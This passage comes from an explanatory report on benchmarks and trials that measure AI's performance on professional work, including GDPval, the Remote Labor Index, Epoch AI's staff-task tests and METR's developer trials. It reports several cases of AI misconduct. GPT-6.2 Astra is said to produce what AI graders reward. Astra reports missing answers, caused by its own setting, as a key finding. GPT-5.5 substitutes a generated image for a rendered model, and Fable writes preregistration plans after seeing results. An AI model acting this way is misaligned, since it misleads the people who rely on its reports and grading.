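GDPval-AA also uses an AI model as its judge. The Center for AI Safety built an AI judge for the Remote Labor Index that opened the files and inspected them as a client would, and set its strictness to match human verdicts on four older models. On newer models, the judge passed far too many projects. It passed 17.9% of GPT-5.5's projects and 18.8% of Claude Opus 4.8's, while people passed 6.25% and 8.33%. It still ranked the models in nearly the right order, which suggests that GDPval-AA is more reliable for ranking models than for measuring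 the gaps between them.

### Time saved after checking and redoing

OpenAI's *Measuring the performance of our models on real-world tasks* (2025) claims that AI models complete GDPval tasks roughly 100 times faster and 100 times cheaper than experts. The claim counts only the model's running time and the price of using it. Patwardhan and colleagues also work out what happens when an expert checks the result and does the task by hand if it isn't good enough. The expected time is

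M + R + (1 − w)H

where M is the time the model takes, R is the time to review its work, H is the time the expert needs to do the task, and w is the chance that the AI's work is good enough, for which they use the model's win rate.

On the 220 public tasks, the expert's own work (H) averages 404 minutes and the review (R) averages 109 minutes. GPT-5 took about four and a half minutes, roughly 90 times faster than the expert, and its w was 0.39. The expected time is therefore 4.5 + 109 + 0.61 × 404, or about 360 minutes, so the expert works only 1.12 times faster than without AI. The same calculation in dollars, with $361 for the expert's own work, $86 for the review and less than a dollar for the model, gives a cost 1.18 times lower.

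If the expert instead keeps asking GPT-5 for new attempts until one is good enough, the expected time falls to (M + R)/w, about 291 minutes, making the work 1.39 times faster and 1.63 times cheaper. This assumes that every attempt has the same chance of success. A model that fails because it can't read a technical drawing will probably fail again, though an expert who has seen the mistake can write a better request.

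In the single-attempt version, AI saves time only if w exceeds (M + R)/H, which is about 28% here. GPT-4o, at 12.5%, made the expert slower. A model that never failed would make the expert only about 3.6 times faster, because review would still take 109 minutes. At GPT-5.5's 84.9%, the expert would be about 2.3 times faster, if review takes as long as it did in 2025. These figures apply only to the aided tasks.

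The speed-up depends as much on the standard for "good enough" as on the model. The calculation assumes the expert redoes everything that lost to the human version, including work that other experts considered usable. If the expert had accepted the usable work, GPT-5's speed-up would have been about 2.2 instead of 1.12. However, the calculation leaves out catastrophic mistakes that go unnoticed, which can cost far more than the hours saved. It also ignores the time firms already spend reviewing human work, which makes AI look slightly worse than it is.

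### The Remote Labor Index

Mazeika, Gatti and colleagues (2025), in *Remote Labor Index*, collected mostly work that had already been sold, whereas GDPval's professionals wrote their tasks for the test. They recruited 358 experienced freelancers on Upwork, an online marketplace, and paid them $41 on average to hand over a past project with the brief, the input files and the finished product. They added some projects from elsewhere on the web and commissioned a few themselves. The final 240 projects fall into 23 of Upwork's 64 categories and represent more than 6,000 hours of work worth over $140,000. The average project took 28.9 hours.

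The Remote Labor Index leaves out a good deal of remote work. Mazeika and colleagues excluded physical jobs, projects that involve talking to the client or working in a team, and work whose results take time to appear, such as search-engine optimisation. They also excluded anything that judges couldn't inspect in a web browser, which removed back-end programming. The remaining projects tend to produce things one can look at or listen to.

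Three people compare each AI result with the freelancer's and decide by majority whether a reasonable client would accept it as the commissioned work and whether it fulfils the brief at least as well as the freelancer's did. The automation rate is the share of projects that pass. Judges took 11.4 minutes on average, compared with more than an hour for GDPval. Mazeika and colleagues report that the judges agreed 94.4% of the time, but this is weaker evidence of reliable judging than it looks, because nearly everything failed in 2025. Two judges who each passed 3% of projects at random would also have agreed 94% of the time. Agreement will be harder to reach, and more informative, now that the best model passes two projects in five.

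| Results published | Best agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| By February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| July 2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

The July update also included GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.8, which scored 8.3%. Some reports, such as the newsletter Import AI (2026), give Fable 5's score as 16.1%. That figure covers the 218 projects that judges could assess before the US government restricted access to the model, according to The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*. If Fable 5 had failed all 22 remaining projects, its score would have been 14.6%. The Center's 15.8% corresponds to 38 passes out of all 240 projects.

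Welingelichte Kringen reports the Center's view that the best score doubles every three months, and the figures in the table fit that. But the pace depends heavily on Fable 5.2. Without it, the doubling time would be about four months. The runner-up in November, Claude Opus 5.5, scored 21.3%, just ahead of GPT-6 Astra at 20.8%, and Fable 5.2's predecessor scored 17.9%. The doubling also can't continue for long, because a score above 40% can double at most once.

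Better equipment accounts for part of the rise. According to Brand and Burnham, the first agents had one hour per project and a computer with little of the relevant software. By July the Center was giving each agent up to 24 hours, a graphics processor when the project called for one, and a desktop with more than 30 professional programs for 3D modelling, drawing, video and sound. It had also added a second agent to criticise the first one's work as a demanding client would, because agents tend to overrate their own work. These changes are fair, since a business would use the best set-up it could get. But the 2025 scores understate what the models of that time could have done with better equipment, and the trend reflects progress in tools as well as in models.

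### What passes and what fails

The few projects that agents completed successfully in 2025 mostly involved sound, images or text. Agents made sound effects for a retro video game, separated a singer's voice from the accompaniment, designed logos and advertisements, wrote reports and gathered data from websites. They also did well on interactive charts, which need only code. Manus, the best agent, completed 2.5% of the projects but earned 1.2% of the money on offer ($1,720 out of $143,991), so the projects it completed paid less than average.

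Mazeika and colleagues categorized the reasons judges wrote in about 400 evaluations. Of the AI's results, 45.6% were of poor quality, 35.7% were incomplete, 17.6% had corrupt or unusable files, and 14.8% were inconsistent from one file to the next. Some had several of these faults. One agent delivered an eight-second video when the client wanted eight minutes. Others produced childlike drawings, made floor plans that didn't match the client's sketches, or showed a house whose appearance changed from one view to the next.

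By July 2026 the failures had become subtler. One client wanted a 3D model and photorealistic pictures of an engagement ring with its stone changed to a different cut. Fable 5's ring looked far better than earlier models' rings, but on closer inspection the claws holding the stone were crude. In an architecture project, GPT-5.5 delivered an attractive picture of a redesigned bathroom, but it had made the picture with an image generator instead of rendering it from its 3D model, which was malformed and had no surface textures. A judge who looked only at the picture might have accepted the work. The Center notes that none of the three Fable 5 results it displayed would have been acceptable as finished work.

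Sound, images, reports and data gathering were still the strongest areas in November. The hardest projects were still those in which many files must fit together, such as building plans or a 3D house that has to look right from every side. Programming projects also often went wrong.

### Why the same model scores 85% and 6%

Brand and Burnham compared the two tests with a third, APEX-Agents, which the company Mercor built from the work of investment bankers, management consultants and corporate lawyers. The table draws mainly on their comparison.

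| | GDPval | APEX-Agents | Remote Labor Index |
|---|---|---|---|
| Number of tasks | 1,320 | 480 | 240 |
| Origin | Experts wrote them | Experts wrote them, then made them harder for AI | Mostly past freelance projects |
| Usual output | Documents, spreadsheets, slides | Short text answers | 3D models, drawings, video, sound |
| Average human time | 7 hours | 2 hours | 29 hours |
| Judge | Experts who don't know which work is human | An AI with a checklist | People who know which work is human |
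| Best score, February 2026 | 74% | 30% | 4% |

The largest difference is probably the kind of output required. Language models learned mainly from text and write it well, and a report or a spreadsheet is mostly text. To make a good 3D model or animation, an agent has to operate graphical software and look at the result as a client would. Mazeika and colleagues found that many failures came from agents being unable to check and correct their own visual work. GDPval provides some support for this. When OpenAI instructed GPT-5 to turn its documents into images and inspect them before submitting, the share of runs in which it did so rose from 15% to 97%, and its win rate rose by five percentage points.

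Longer tasks seem to be harder within one kind of work, but the kind of work matters more than the length. GDPval scores fall steadily as tasks get longer. But APEX-Agents has the shortest tasks of the three benchmarks and a much lower top score than GDPval, and on the Remote Labor Index the success rate is flat or rises slightly with the time the freelancer needed. The Center therefore decided not to calculate time horizons as METR does. Current agents can't do some jobs that a skilled person does quickly, such as writing down music by ear or trying out a real-time game, but they finish some digital art and coding in minutes that would take a person hours.

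Both tests give more complete instructions than an ordinary assignment. Experts rated 89% of GDPval requests as well specified. When OpenAI cut the requests to 42% of their length, leaving out hints such as where to find a figure or how to format the result, GPT-5 did worse and struggled to work out the context. In design work, however, much of what the client wants is not in the brief. Mazeika and colleagues first tried grading with checklists but dropped them because an agent could satisfy every item and still produce something no professional would deliver. The Remote Labor Index therefore tests taste and finish, which are hard to specify.

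Passing also means something different on each benchmark. A GDPval grader picks the better of two unlabelled documents, and a clear, well laid out one may win despite a small error. Brand and Burnham point out that we know little about whether graders judged as a paying customer would or went by appearances. A Remote Labor Index judge knows which work is the freelancer's and treats it as the standard, and one broken file can make a whole project fail. That is closer to how a client behaves, but it may also make judges stricter with the AI. A second freelancer working from the same brief would probably fail sometimes too, as accepted human code did when METR had maintainers review it again. Human level on the Remote Labor Index is therefore below 100%, so 41.3% is a little closer to human level than it seems.

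GDPval may also have become easier over time for reasons unrelated to models' ability. More than half of its tasks depend on searching the live web, and about 5% are set at a time that has now passed. One task is to analyze the energy market in the first half of 2025, which is easier once that period is over. Its 220 public tasks could also be in the training data of newer models, while the Remote Labor Index keeps 230 of its 240 projects private.

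### What a perfect score would leave undone

Brand and Burnham note that even top scores would not show that AI could do a whole digital profession, because each test consists of single assignments. The agent gets one request, works alone and hands in one result. It cannot ask what the client meant or revise a draft after comments, and it does not need to know a company's policies, its earlier decisions or what its other staff are doing. GDPval leaves out work that depends on unwritten knowledge, confidential data, a company's own software or conversations with other people. Its public tasks touch on 208 of the 1,470 tasks that O*NET lists for the occupations it includes.

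Brand and Burnham think AI with high scores would change how people do these jobs, much as coding agents changed programming. AI would do more of the tasks, and people would spend more of their time planning, delegating and checking. The automated share f would rise but stay below 1.

Mazeika and colleagues are more willing to generalise. A pocket calculator replaced human calculators but couldn't do their next jobs, because it had no general abilities. An AI that could do all current remote work, without having trained on the test, would probably have many of the same general skills as people and could learn new jobs as they appeared. The two sides disagree about whether success at separate assignments is good evidence of the abilities needed to connect them. Mazeika and colleagues accept that their test can't settle this, since an AI that passed all 240 projects might still do badly at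 the client contact and teamwork they excluded. Brand and Burnham's objection is weaker for freelancers than for employees, because a freelancer gets little more than a brief and some files. It is strong for a salaried analyst, and the tests so far give little reason to doubt it.

### Newer tests of professional work

Test designers have started to include some of the disorder of real work that earlier tests left out. APEX-Agents hides the relevant documents among files from unrelated clients and half-finished projects. Agents' Last Exam, a test of multistep professional assignments, has tasks at three levels of difficulty. In June 2026 the best set-up, GPT-5.5 in OpenAI's coding tool Codex, fully passed 24.0% of the tasks, according to The Executive Brief's *GPT-5.5 tops Agents' Last Exam with 24.0%*. Its average score was 42.8% with credit for partly completed tasks. Most set-ups passed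 no tasks at the hardest level.

Scores have climbed quickly since then. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, from September, gives 59.3% for that model and 55.5% for Claude Opus 5. GPT-6.2 Astra scored 5.2 points higher than GPT-6 Astra in November, which would put it at about 64.5% if the test and its scoring had not changed. It also scored 5.5 points higher than Claude Fable 5.2, at about 5% of the cost per task. According to IBTimes UK's *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work* (2026), this comparison gives partial credit and covers all 122 tasks for Astra but only 113 for Fable 5.2, because a fallback model was used on the other nine. If June's results are any guide, the share of tasks that Astra completes in full, which matters to a client who needs a finished product, is a good deal lower than 64.5%.

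AutomationBench is harder for the same models. GPT-6 Astra scored 41.4% in September, Claude Fable 5.1 31.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol, OpenAI's previous leading model, 18.1%. Artificial Analysis runs its own version, in which agents work across simulated copies of online business software, and measures how much of each task an agent gets done without breaking the rules.

Which model scores highest depends on the test. Fable 5.2 passes about twice as many Remote Labor Index projects as any other model on the November leaderboard, which came out a week before GPT-6.2 Astra. OpenAI reports that Astra passes more than twice as often as Fable 5.2 on the software company Harvey's benchmark of legal assignments, where a single material error, such as an invented citation, means a score of zero. OpenAI also tested Astra on questions about real spreadsheets and reports, with five independent attempts at each.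 It was right all five times on 62.5% of the questions and wrong at least once on the rest, so anyone relying on a single answer would still have to check it.

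## Epoch AI's tests of AI on its own staff's work

Epoch AI has given models the work its own staff do and judged the results as it would judge a colleague's, whereas GDPval and the Remote Labor Index use assignments collected from many professionals. One Epoch researcher ran an informal test in February 2026, and Epoch repeated it more systematically in October and November.

### One researcher's job

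In Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job?* (2026), senior researcher Anson Ho tested AI on three tasks from his own work that he expected to be fairly hard for it. He wanted a better guide to automation than benchmark scores, which had risen much faster than AI's effect on the economy. He spent 30 to 60 minutes getting AI to do each task, then asked whether he would use the result, and he would not have used any of the three.

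One task was to copy an interactive web page for GATE, Epoch's economic model of AI automation. The page lets visitors change the model's parameters, of which there are more than forty, and see the effect on growth. Ho gave Anthropic's coding agent, Claude Code, the academic paper, the original page, descriptions of the charts and the range of each parameter. Claude Code quickly built a page that looked good and worked, but many of its predictions were far from the real model's. In the copy, growth in world output started at 5–6% a year, fell to 3% as automation spread, and rose back to 5–6% near full automation. The copy also lacked the original's mode for comparing two sets of parameters.

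For the writing task, Claude Opus 4.5 had to turn survey results into a newsletter article. Ho had already published an article on the same survey, about how well people had forecast AI progress in 2025, so Claude didn't have to think of the topic. Claude's first draft had no graphs or links, left out some of the survey questions, and explained the forecasters' mistakes with claims it had no evidence for. After two rounds of feedback from Ho, with about forty comments in total, Claude added the graphs and links but introduced new problems. Ho decided it would be easier to rewrite the article from scratch.

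The last task, which takes Ho about two hours, was to move a finished article from Google Docs to Epoch's website and to the newsletter platform Substack. Claude, working through a browser extension, struggled even to copy and paste the text. OpenAI's browser agent, ChatGPT Atlas, got the main text into Substack but invented the footnotes. At one point its cursor hovered over the button that would have sent the garbled article to more than ten thousand subscribers.

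Ho then forecast when AI would succeed on its first try, with the two rounds of comments still allowed for the article.

| Task | Chance of success by the end of 2026 | Even chance by |
|---|---|---|
| Copying the GATE page | 10% | Late 2027 |
| Writing the article | 5% | Late 2028 or early 2029 |
| Publishing the article | 10% | Mid-2028 |

For the web page, Ho relied on METR's time horizons, which he expected to reach about a day by December. He thought the page would take a person several days. The publishing forecast also fits METR's much shorter horizons for operating a computer through its screen, which were then about three to seven and a half minutes. At two doublings a year, those would reach Ho's two hours between early and late 2028.

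Ho had no such trend for writing and calls that forecast "vibes-based". He finds writing easier than building the web page but expects AI to take longer to learn it, because progress in writing is hard to measure and AI companies have more to gain from coding. By his figures for job numbers and median pay, US software engineers together earn about nine times as much as writers and editors.

When AI can do all three tasks, Ho expects to keep his job and move to whatever AI still does badly. If Claude became better than Epoch's staff at preparing podcast questions, for example, the hard part would be following up on a guest's answers during the recording. Ho thinks people who reduce a job to one activity and forecast when AI will master it usually predict automation too early, because they don't notice the other bottlenecks until they reach them.

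### The Epoch Automation Reports

Epoch expanded the exercise into a series called the Epoch Automation Reports. The October 2026 report tested six models on five categories of work that staff do regularly, including graphic design and planning research projects. The models had to gather context and use software, as an employee would. Hong and colleagues score a model by the share of items it meets on a rubric, which lists what Epoch would judge an employee's work on. A score of 100% would mean Epoch would be content to leave the task to AI.

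Claude Fable 5.1 and GPT-6 Astra led in October with 65% each. Models generally did better at well-defined work such as coding and data analysis, and worse when they had to use judgement or pick up a pattern from examples. Fable 5.1 had many examples of Epoch's graphics to learn from, but crammed so much into its own that the point was hard to see. Epoch's designer made a clean, simple chart for the same assignment.

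In November, Hong tested Claude Fable 5.2, GPT-6.2 Astra and four other models, again grading the work by hand. Fable 5.2 averaged 82% and GPT-6.2 Astra 65%. No model met the employee standard on any task, but two Claude models reached the standard Epoch expects of a contractor on the task of analyzing a data center.

No model passed any of the tasks, partly because of how Epoch chooses them. Before publishing the October results, it dropped a basic chart-making task because Fable 5.1 could usually produce an acceptable chart in one try. Epoch now partly automates that step in its daily work. It has also advertised for an evaluations researcher who will update the tasks and rubrics as AI improves. The tests therefore cover work that AI can't yet do to Epoch's standard and leave out some staff work that it can. If Epoch changed the tasks between October and November, the rise from Fable 5.1's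 65% to Fable 5.2's 82% is an unreliable measure of progress.

Grading by hand is slow, but AI judges can be far too lenient, as the Center for AI Safety found on the Remote Labor Index. According to The Decoder, the Center says this is because a judge has to open the files in professional software and examine them as a client would, which is what current agents do worst. An AI judge therefore tends to miss the same faults as the AI that did the work.

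### Why two equal models scored 17 points apart

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines a model's results on many benchmarks into one number. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 166 and Fable 5.1 scored 164, and a few weeks later the two were also level in tests on Epoch's own work. Their successors are still roughly tied on the index, and Astra scored higher on Agents' Last Exam, but Fable 5.2 is 17 points ahead in the tests on Epoch's work.

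One possible reason is that Astra has trouble working out what people want. Zvi Mowshowitz, who writes a newsletter on AI, argues in *Astra 6.2's Brain Gets Smart But Its Head Gets Dumb* that Astra solves extremely hard problems but often misreads the request, and that it is very good at producing what an AI grader will reward. A model like that would do well on benchmarks with precise instructions and worse on work for a colleague who expects it to fill in the gaps. His argument rests mostly on his own impression and his reading of other users' reactions, though OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said at the launch that the company had more work to do on making its models "nice to work with".

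Fable 5.2's 17-point lead over Astra could also come from a small part of the test. If the November average weighted five categories equally, as October's appears to have done, the lead totals 85 points across the five. Fable 5.2 could have gained most of those points in one or two categories and been about level with Astra in the rest.

### Failures of judgement in research tasks

The models' research showed weaknesses that a coding test would probably miss. Hong found that they reused existing ideas, settled for their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. The October models had already shown some of these weaknesses. They could suggest promising research directions but struggled to turn them into experiments that someone could run.

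One mistake spoiled GPT-6 Astra's pilot experiment in October. Astra was testing other AI models and set their token budget, the limit on how much text each could produce, so low that 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then reported the missing answers as a key finding about what the models could do. Reading a few of the failed runs would probably have revealed the cause, and Astra could then have raised the limit and rerun the experiment. Its report could look complete to a reader who didn't check the settings.

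The models also preferred their own output to better work by people. This makes it risky to have a model review its own drafts or choose between its work and a person's, although that would be the easiest way to reduce the time people spend checking.

Ethan Mollick, an entrepreneurship professor, found similar problems when he tried Fable 5.2 for his newsletter, One Useful Thing. He asked it to find an open question in his field, collect data and write a paper. The paper estimated that new company registrations rose by about 17% when Colorado cut its filing fee from $50 to $1, and fell by about 17% when the UK raised its fee from £12 to £50. Mollick thought the research design was clever and, on a first read, better than he would expect from second-year PhD students.

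He also thought the paper was unpublishable as it stood. It was 182 pages long because Fable had answered every criticism with a new analysis and never cut anything. Mollick had asked it to preregister the study, which means publicly committing to a plan before seeing the results. But Fable kept its plans inside the project and wrote some of them after it already had some results. The paper took less than an hour of Mollick's time, but nobody has fully checked it.

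Mollick is much more impressed by Fable 5.2 than Epoch's results might suggest, partly because he compares it with students, while Epoch compares it with its staff. But both describe much the same lack of judgement. When Mollick had Fable build a website recreating a famous 1941 literature course, its first version was accurate but dull. It fixed each problem within minutes once he pointed it out, but hadn't found any of them itself. AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* describes a similar weakness in agents that worked on the questions behind two unpublished AI papers.

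### The February forecasts ten months later

Epoch doesn't seem to have repeated Ho's three tasks, so later results are only indirect evidence about his forecasts. His 10% for the web page now looks low. He assumed that time horizons would double twice a year, which would have put them at eight or nine hours in May, but the best model had already reached at least 16 by then. Mollick's tests also suggest that Fable 5.2 is good at building things from very little instruction. It worked out how to control a small keyboard that had no public documentation he knew of, then wrote six games for it on the first try. But Ho's main worry was the economic model behind the page, which is numerically unstable and needs repeated checking and adjustment. AI models tend to settle for a first attempt, which would be a problem there.

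The 5% for the article looks about right. Ho thought data analysis, graphs and not knowing his preferences held Claude back more than its prose did, and AI can now usually make Epoch's basic charts. AI still has trouble deciding which findings matter and how much to put in a graphic, and those decisions are a large part of writing an article from data. Ho's two rounds of comments would help, since Fable 5.2 corrects faults quickly once someone points them out.

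### How far the results apply elsewhere

Epoch is a small research organisation, and its results provide little direct evidence about law firms or hospitals. Its tasks also cover only part of its staff's work. The average score doesn't reflect how many hours staff spend on each kind of work, so it can't be converted into a share of work automated (f).

Epoch's graders want work that fits its house style, so the employee standard is partly a matter of taste. Another organisation might have accepted Fable 5.1's crowded graphic. But real employers have tastes too, and new employees have to learn them. As on the Remote Labor Index, humans may also score below 100%, since even experienced staff might miss some rubric items.

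The results also depend on how much effort people put into instructing the models. Ho says he could have done much more to help the agents, but he wanted the test to reflect how he used AI. People with more elaborate set-ups would probably have got better results. He recommends that economists, lawyers and others repeat the exercise with three of their own regular tasks, which would show whether Epoch's experience is typical.

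### What a 65% score means for the person who checks the work

A score of 65% doesn't mean that AI has done 65% of the work. Hong and colleagues point out that the models may be meeting the easier rubric items, and that Epoch would have rejected each of these results or sent it back for changes if a person had submitted it. The time AI saves depends on how long it takes to find and fix the faults.

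Suppose a task takes an employee eight hours and checking the AI's version takes two, roughly the same proportion as in GDPval. If every rubric item takes equally long to fix, a result that scores 65% takes 2.8 hours to fix after checking. The employee finishes in 4.8 hours, a speed-up (u) of about 1.7. With Fable 5.2's score of 82%, the task takes about 3.4 hours, a speed-up of 2.3.

The employee may save no time if the failed items are the hard ones. If the missing 35% of the rubric accounts for three-quarters of an eight-hour task, repairs take six hours and checking takes two, which is as long as doing the task by hand. Some faults also can't be fixed without redoing other work. Someone who found Astra's token budget mistake would have had to rerun the failed part of the experiment and rewrite the conclusions.

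Even perfect work would give only a fourfold speed-up here if the employee still spent two hours checking it, so the gain is much larger once people can stop checking. Hong and colleagues therefore expect AI to have much more economic impact as it reaches human quality on more tasks. People can't quite stop checking even Epoch's basic charts, because Fable 5.1 gets them right on the first try only most of the time.

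## Controlled trials of people working with and without AI

The time savings estimated above for GDPval and Epoch AI's tests depend on guesses about how long people take to check and repair AI's work. A randomised controlled trial measures that time. Researchers randomly assign who may use AI, or on which tasks, and compare the results. The two groups then differ on average only in their access to AI, and the difference in their results includes the time people spend writing prompts, waiting, checking and starting again.

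Controlled trials measure how much workers gain from having AI. That gain depends on what the AI can do, which benchmarks measure, and also on workers' mistakes, such as using AI for a task that would have been quicker by hand. Trials are slow, and the tools they tested are often out of date by the time the results come out.

### METR's trial with experienced programmers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) describes the best-known trial, which METR ran between February and June 2025. The 16 developers were regular contributors to open-source projects that averaged more than a million lines of code. They had worked on these projects for an average of five years, and METR paid them $150 an hour.

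Each developer listed real issues to work on, such as bugs and requested features, and forecast how long each would take with and without AI. A simulated coin flip then decided whether AI was allowed on each one. When it was allowed, developers could use any tool or none, and most used the code editor Cursor with Anthropic's Claude 3.5 or 3.7 Sonnet, then among the best models. METR had them define each task before the coin flip because developers with AI may write longer code or split one change into several, which raises counts of output without more work getting done.

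The developers completed 246 tasks, which took two hours on average. They took 19% longer when allowed to use AI (confidence interval 2% to 39%), a speed-up (u) of about 0.84. Before the trial they forecast that AI would cut their time by 24%, and afterwards they still believed it had saved them 20%. A task that takes two hours without AI would therefore have taken about 143 minutes with it, but the developers would have believed it took 96.

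The 34 economists and 54 machine learning experts whom METR asked for forecasts were even further off, predicting that AI would cut task times by 39% and 38% respectively. The developers misjudged the effect of AI, but they forecast fairly accurately which of their tasks would take longest (a correlation of about 0.6 with the real times).

The size of the slowdown is uncertain. Developers reported their own times, and the confidence interval comes close to zero. The ratio of average times gives a slowdown of 34%, which METR adjusted to 19% because the tasks where AI was allowed happened to be slightly harder.

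### Why the developers were slower

Becker and colleagues examined 21 possible explanations for the slowdown, using interviews, surveys and screen recordings, and found evidence for five. The developers knew their code so well that AI had little to add, and they lost the most time on the issues they knew best. They said AI did worse in large, complex projects and didn't use the unwritten knowledge they relied on. AI was also unreliable, and the developers accepted fewer than 44% of its suggestions. Most of them reported making major changes to its code, and reviewing and cleaning up its work took about 9% of their time.

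The remaining explanation is that developers were too optimistic about AI. They could stop using it at any time, so it would not have slowed down anyone who judged it correctly and cared only about speed. Some might have knowingly given up speed for ease, since several said that working with AI took less effort. But developers believed they had been faster, which suggests that most misjudged it.

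Becker and colleagues found evidence against six other explanations for the slowdown. Cheating was rare, with three cases in 54 recordings. Unfamiliar editors did not explain it either, because developers who used similar editors with and without AI still slowed down by 24% when using AI.

The evidence for the other ten explanations was mixed or missing. For instance, only 44% of the developers had used Cursor before, but developers showed no clear improvement over their first 30 to 50 hours with it. They wrote 47% more lines of code per forecast hour when AI was allowed, which might mean they took on more work or just wrote wordier code. All these comparisons split a small sample into even smaller groups, so they are suggestive at best.

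Becker and colleagues expected AI to help more on new projects and in unfamiliar code, and thought better models might soon speed up even these developers.

### METR's follow-up

METR (2026) began a second trial in August 2025 with ten of the original developers and 47 new ones, who together worked on more than 800 tasks. This table shows the change in task time when AI was allowed.

| Developers | Change in time with AI | Confidence interval |
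|---|---|---|
| Early 2025, original 16 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Late 2025, ten of the original 16 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Late 2025, 47 new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both of the later intervals include zero, and METR called the data an unreliable signal of how much AI was helping, mainly because many developers no longer wanted to work without it. Some refused to join because they would have had to do half their tasks without AI. They are probably the developers who gain the most from it, so their absence makes the estimated speed-up too small.

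Between 30% and 50% of the developers who did join told METR they had held back some tasks because they didn't want to do them without AI. One avoided any issue that AI could finish in two hours but that would take 20 hours by hand. Leaving out such tasks also makes the estimate too small. METR had cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably made both problems worse.

Some developers were also less likely to finish tasks randomly assigned to be done without AI, and one finished none of them. If they gave up on the tasks that were slowest by hand, the measured time without AI is too short, and the estimated speed-up is again too small.

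Timing was another problem, because some developers had begun working on a second task while an agent handled the first. If they counted the time spent waiting for the agent, the AI task would look slower than it was. Timing single tasks also misses much of the gain from running several agents at once.

Other problems could push the estimate either way. Developers told METR that the quality of their code, tests and documentation sometimes differed depending on whether they used AI. The time difference understates the gain from AI if the work done with it was more thorough, and overstates the gain if the work was worse. Some developers also chose different kinds of tasks to suit AI's strengths, and hours saved on those may be worth less than hours saved on the work they would otherwise have done.

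*Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment* (2026), a reanalysis by the blogger TFD, found a speed-up of 6% overall and 12% on tasks that developers had expected AI to shorten substantially. The largest speed-up for any single developer was 25%. The larger gain on tasks expected to benefit supports METR's worry, since the withheld tasks were of that kind.

A few withheld tasks could change the result a lot. Suppose that withheld tasks make up a fifth of a developer's work, measured by how long it takes by hand, and that AI makes them four times faster and cuts the time for the rest by 6%. Total time falls by about 20% instead of 6%. METR thinks that the selection affected only a minority of developers and tasks, which limits the error, but the trial can't show how fast the withheld tasks would have gone.

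METR nevertheless thought it likely that AI helped developers more in early 2026 than a year earlier. It based this mainly on conversations with participants, and the raw results also suggest this. The refusals are weaker evidence than they seem, because developers in the first trial also liked AI, and many kept using Cursor even though it had slowed them down. METR's *Progress Report* (2026) states the conclusion more strongly, describing "material acceleration" from newer models, but METR's fuller account calls the data "very weak evidence" for the size of the change.

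### Trials that count output

Microsoft, Accenture and a third large company each gave randomly selected developers an assistant that suggests code as they type. Across the three trials, which included 4,867 developers, those who used the assistant completed about 26% more tasks. The standard error was about 10 percentage points, so the true gain could plausibly be between 6% and 46%. Less experienced developers gained more.

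A study of newer tools, without random assignment, found a similar figure. *Adoption and Impact of Command-Line AI Coding Agents* (Murphy-Hill, Butler and Savelieva, 2026) followed tens of thousands of Microsoft engineers in early 2026, when the company introduced Claude Code and GitHub's Copilot CLI, two agents that carry out whole programming assignments. It estimates that engineers who adopted either tool merged about 24% more pull requests than they otherwise would have, and the gain lasted for all four months of the study.

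These engineers already had AI in their code editors, so the 24% is the gain from agents on top of whatever those tools had added. But the engineers chose whether to use the agents, and those who already merged the most code were more likely to try them, so the estimate depends on how well Murphy-Hill and colleagues adjusted for such differences. They also acknowledge that a merged pull request is not a measure of value. METR's early trial avoided that problem by fixing the tasks in advance.

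### Customer support, consulting and other work

The gains in customer support are clearer. According to the review *AI and jobs*, Brynjolfsson and colleagues found that an AI assistant raised support agents' productivity by 15% on average, and by up to 30% among the less experienced. The most skilled agents gained almost nothing, and their conversations sometimes got slightly worse. The assistant seems to have spread the best agents' practices to novices.

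Ni, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Generative AI in Action*, report a trial among support agents at the Chinese online retailer Alibaba. The company gave randomly chosen agents an AI assistant that drafted a diagnosis of the customer's problem and a proposed solution. Agents could accept, change or ignore the draft.

Agents with the AI assistant finished chats faster and received better ratings, but just as many customers came back with the same problem within three days. A company that judged the tool by customer ratings alone would therefore overestimate its benefit.

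Ni and colleagues also compared agents by their ratings before the trial. The weakest gained most, while the top fifth got worse, with lower ratings and more customers returning for further help. Ni and colleagues think the tool interrupted a routine that already worked well. Alibaba's agents handle several chats at once, and when the best ones used the assistant, they spent longer away from each chat and answered more slowly later on. Over-reliance on AI doesn't seem to be the reason, since the best agents used it less than others.

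AI also helps workers do tasks they haven't learned. In *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, Wiles, Krayer and colleagues gave 573 consultants data-science tasks that were outside their skills and that ChatGPT couldn't solve alone. Consultants with ChatGPT scored higher than those without it, but lower than expert data scientists. Afterwards, those who had used ChatGPT were no better at answering technical questions without it.

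Brosch, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Task Expansion with Generative AI*, studied 673 final-year IT apprentices at twelve German vocational schools. AI raised the apprentices' productivity by 26–31 percentage points on tasks beyond their formal training, and their understanding of the tasks was no worse immediately afterwards. If AI lets workers do tasks that used to need someone more senior, firms may gain by dividing work differently. A trial of people doing their usual jobs would not measure that gain.

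In most of these trials, the people who started out weakest gained the most. Gálvez and Lombardi (2026), in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps?*, had 1,174 adults solve a business problem with or without AI. Everyone did better with AI, and people with less education improved substantially more. But when everyone then worked without AI, education still affected how well they did.

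Skill in using AI can matter more than general ability. In *Generative AI and the Productivity Divide*, Anand and Idan (2026) randomly assigned people to study a technical subject with AI or with ordinary materials. Neither grades nor prior knowledge predicted who would benefit. The people who gained most were good at getting useful answers from the AI and checking them, while those who were bad at this gained little or did worse. The apprentices who knew more about AI also generally gained more.

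AI therefore seems to help people most when it knows something they don't and they can tell whether its answer is right. The developers in METR's first trial could judge the code very well but had little to learn from the AI. Experts might gain more as models improve, because an AI that is better than they are can help them too. Many of the tools in these trials were much weaker than those of late 2026, so we can learn little from the results about how much today's best workers would gain.

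### What people feel and what researchers measure

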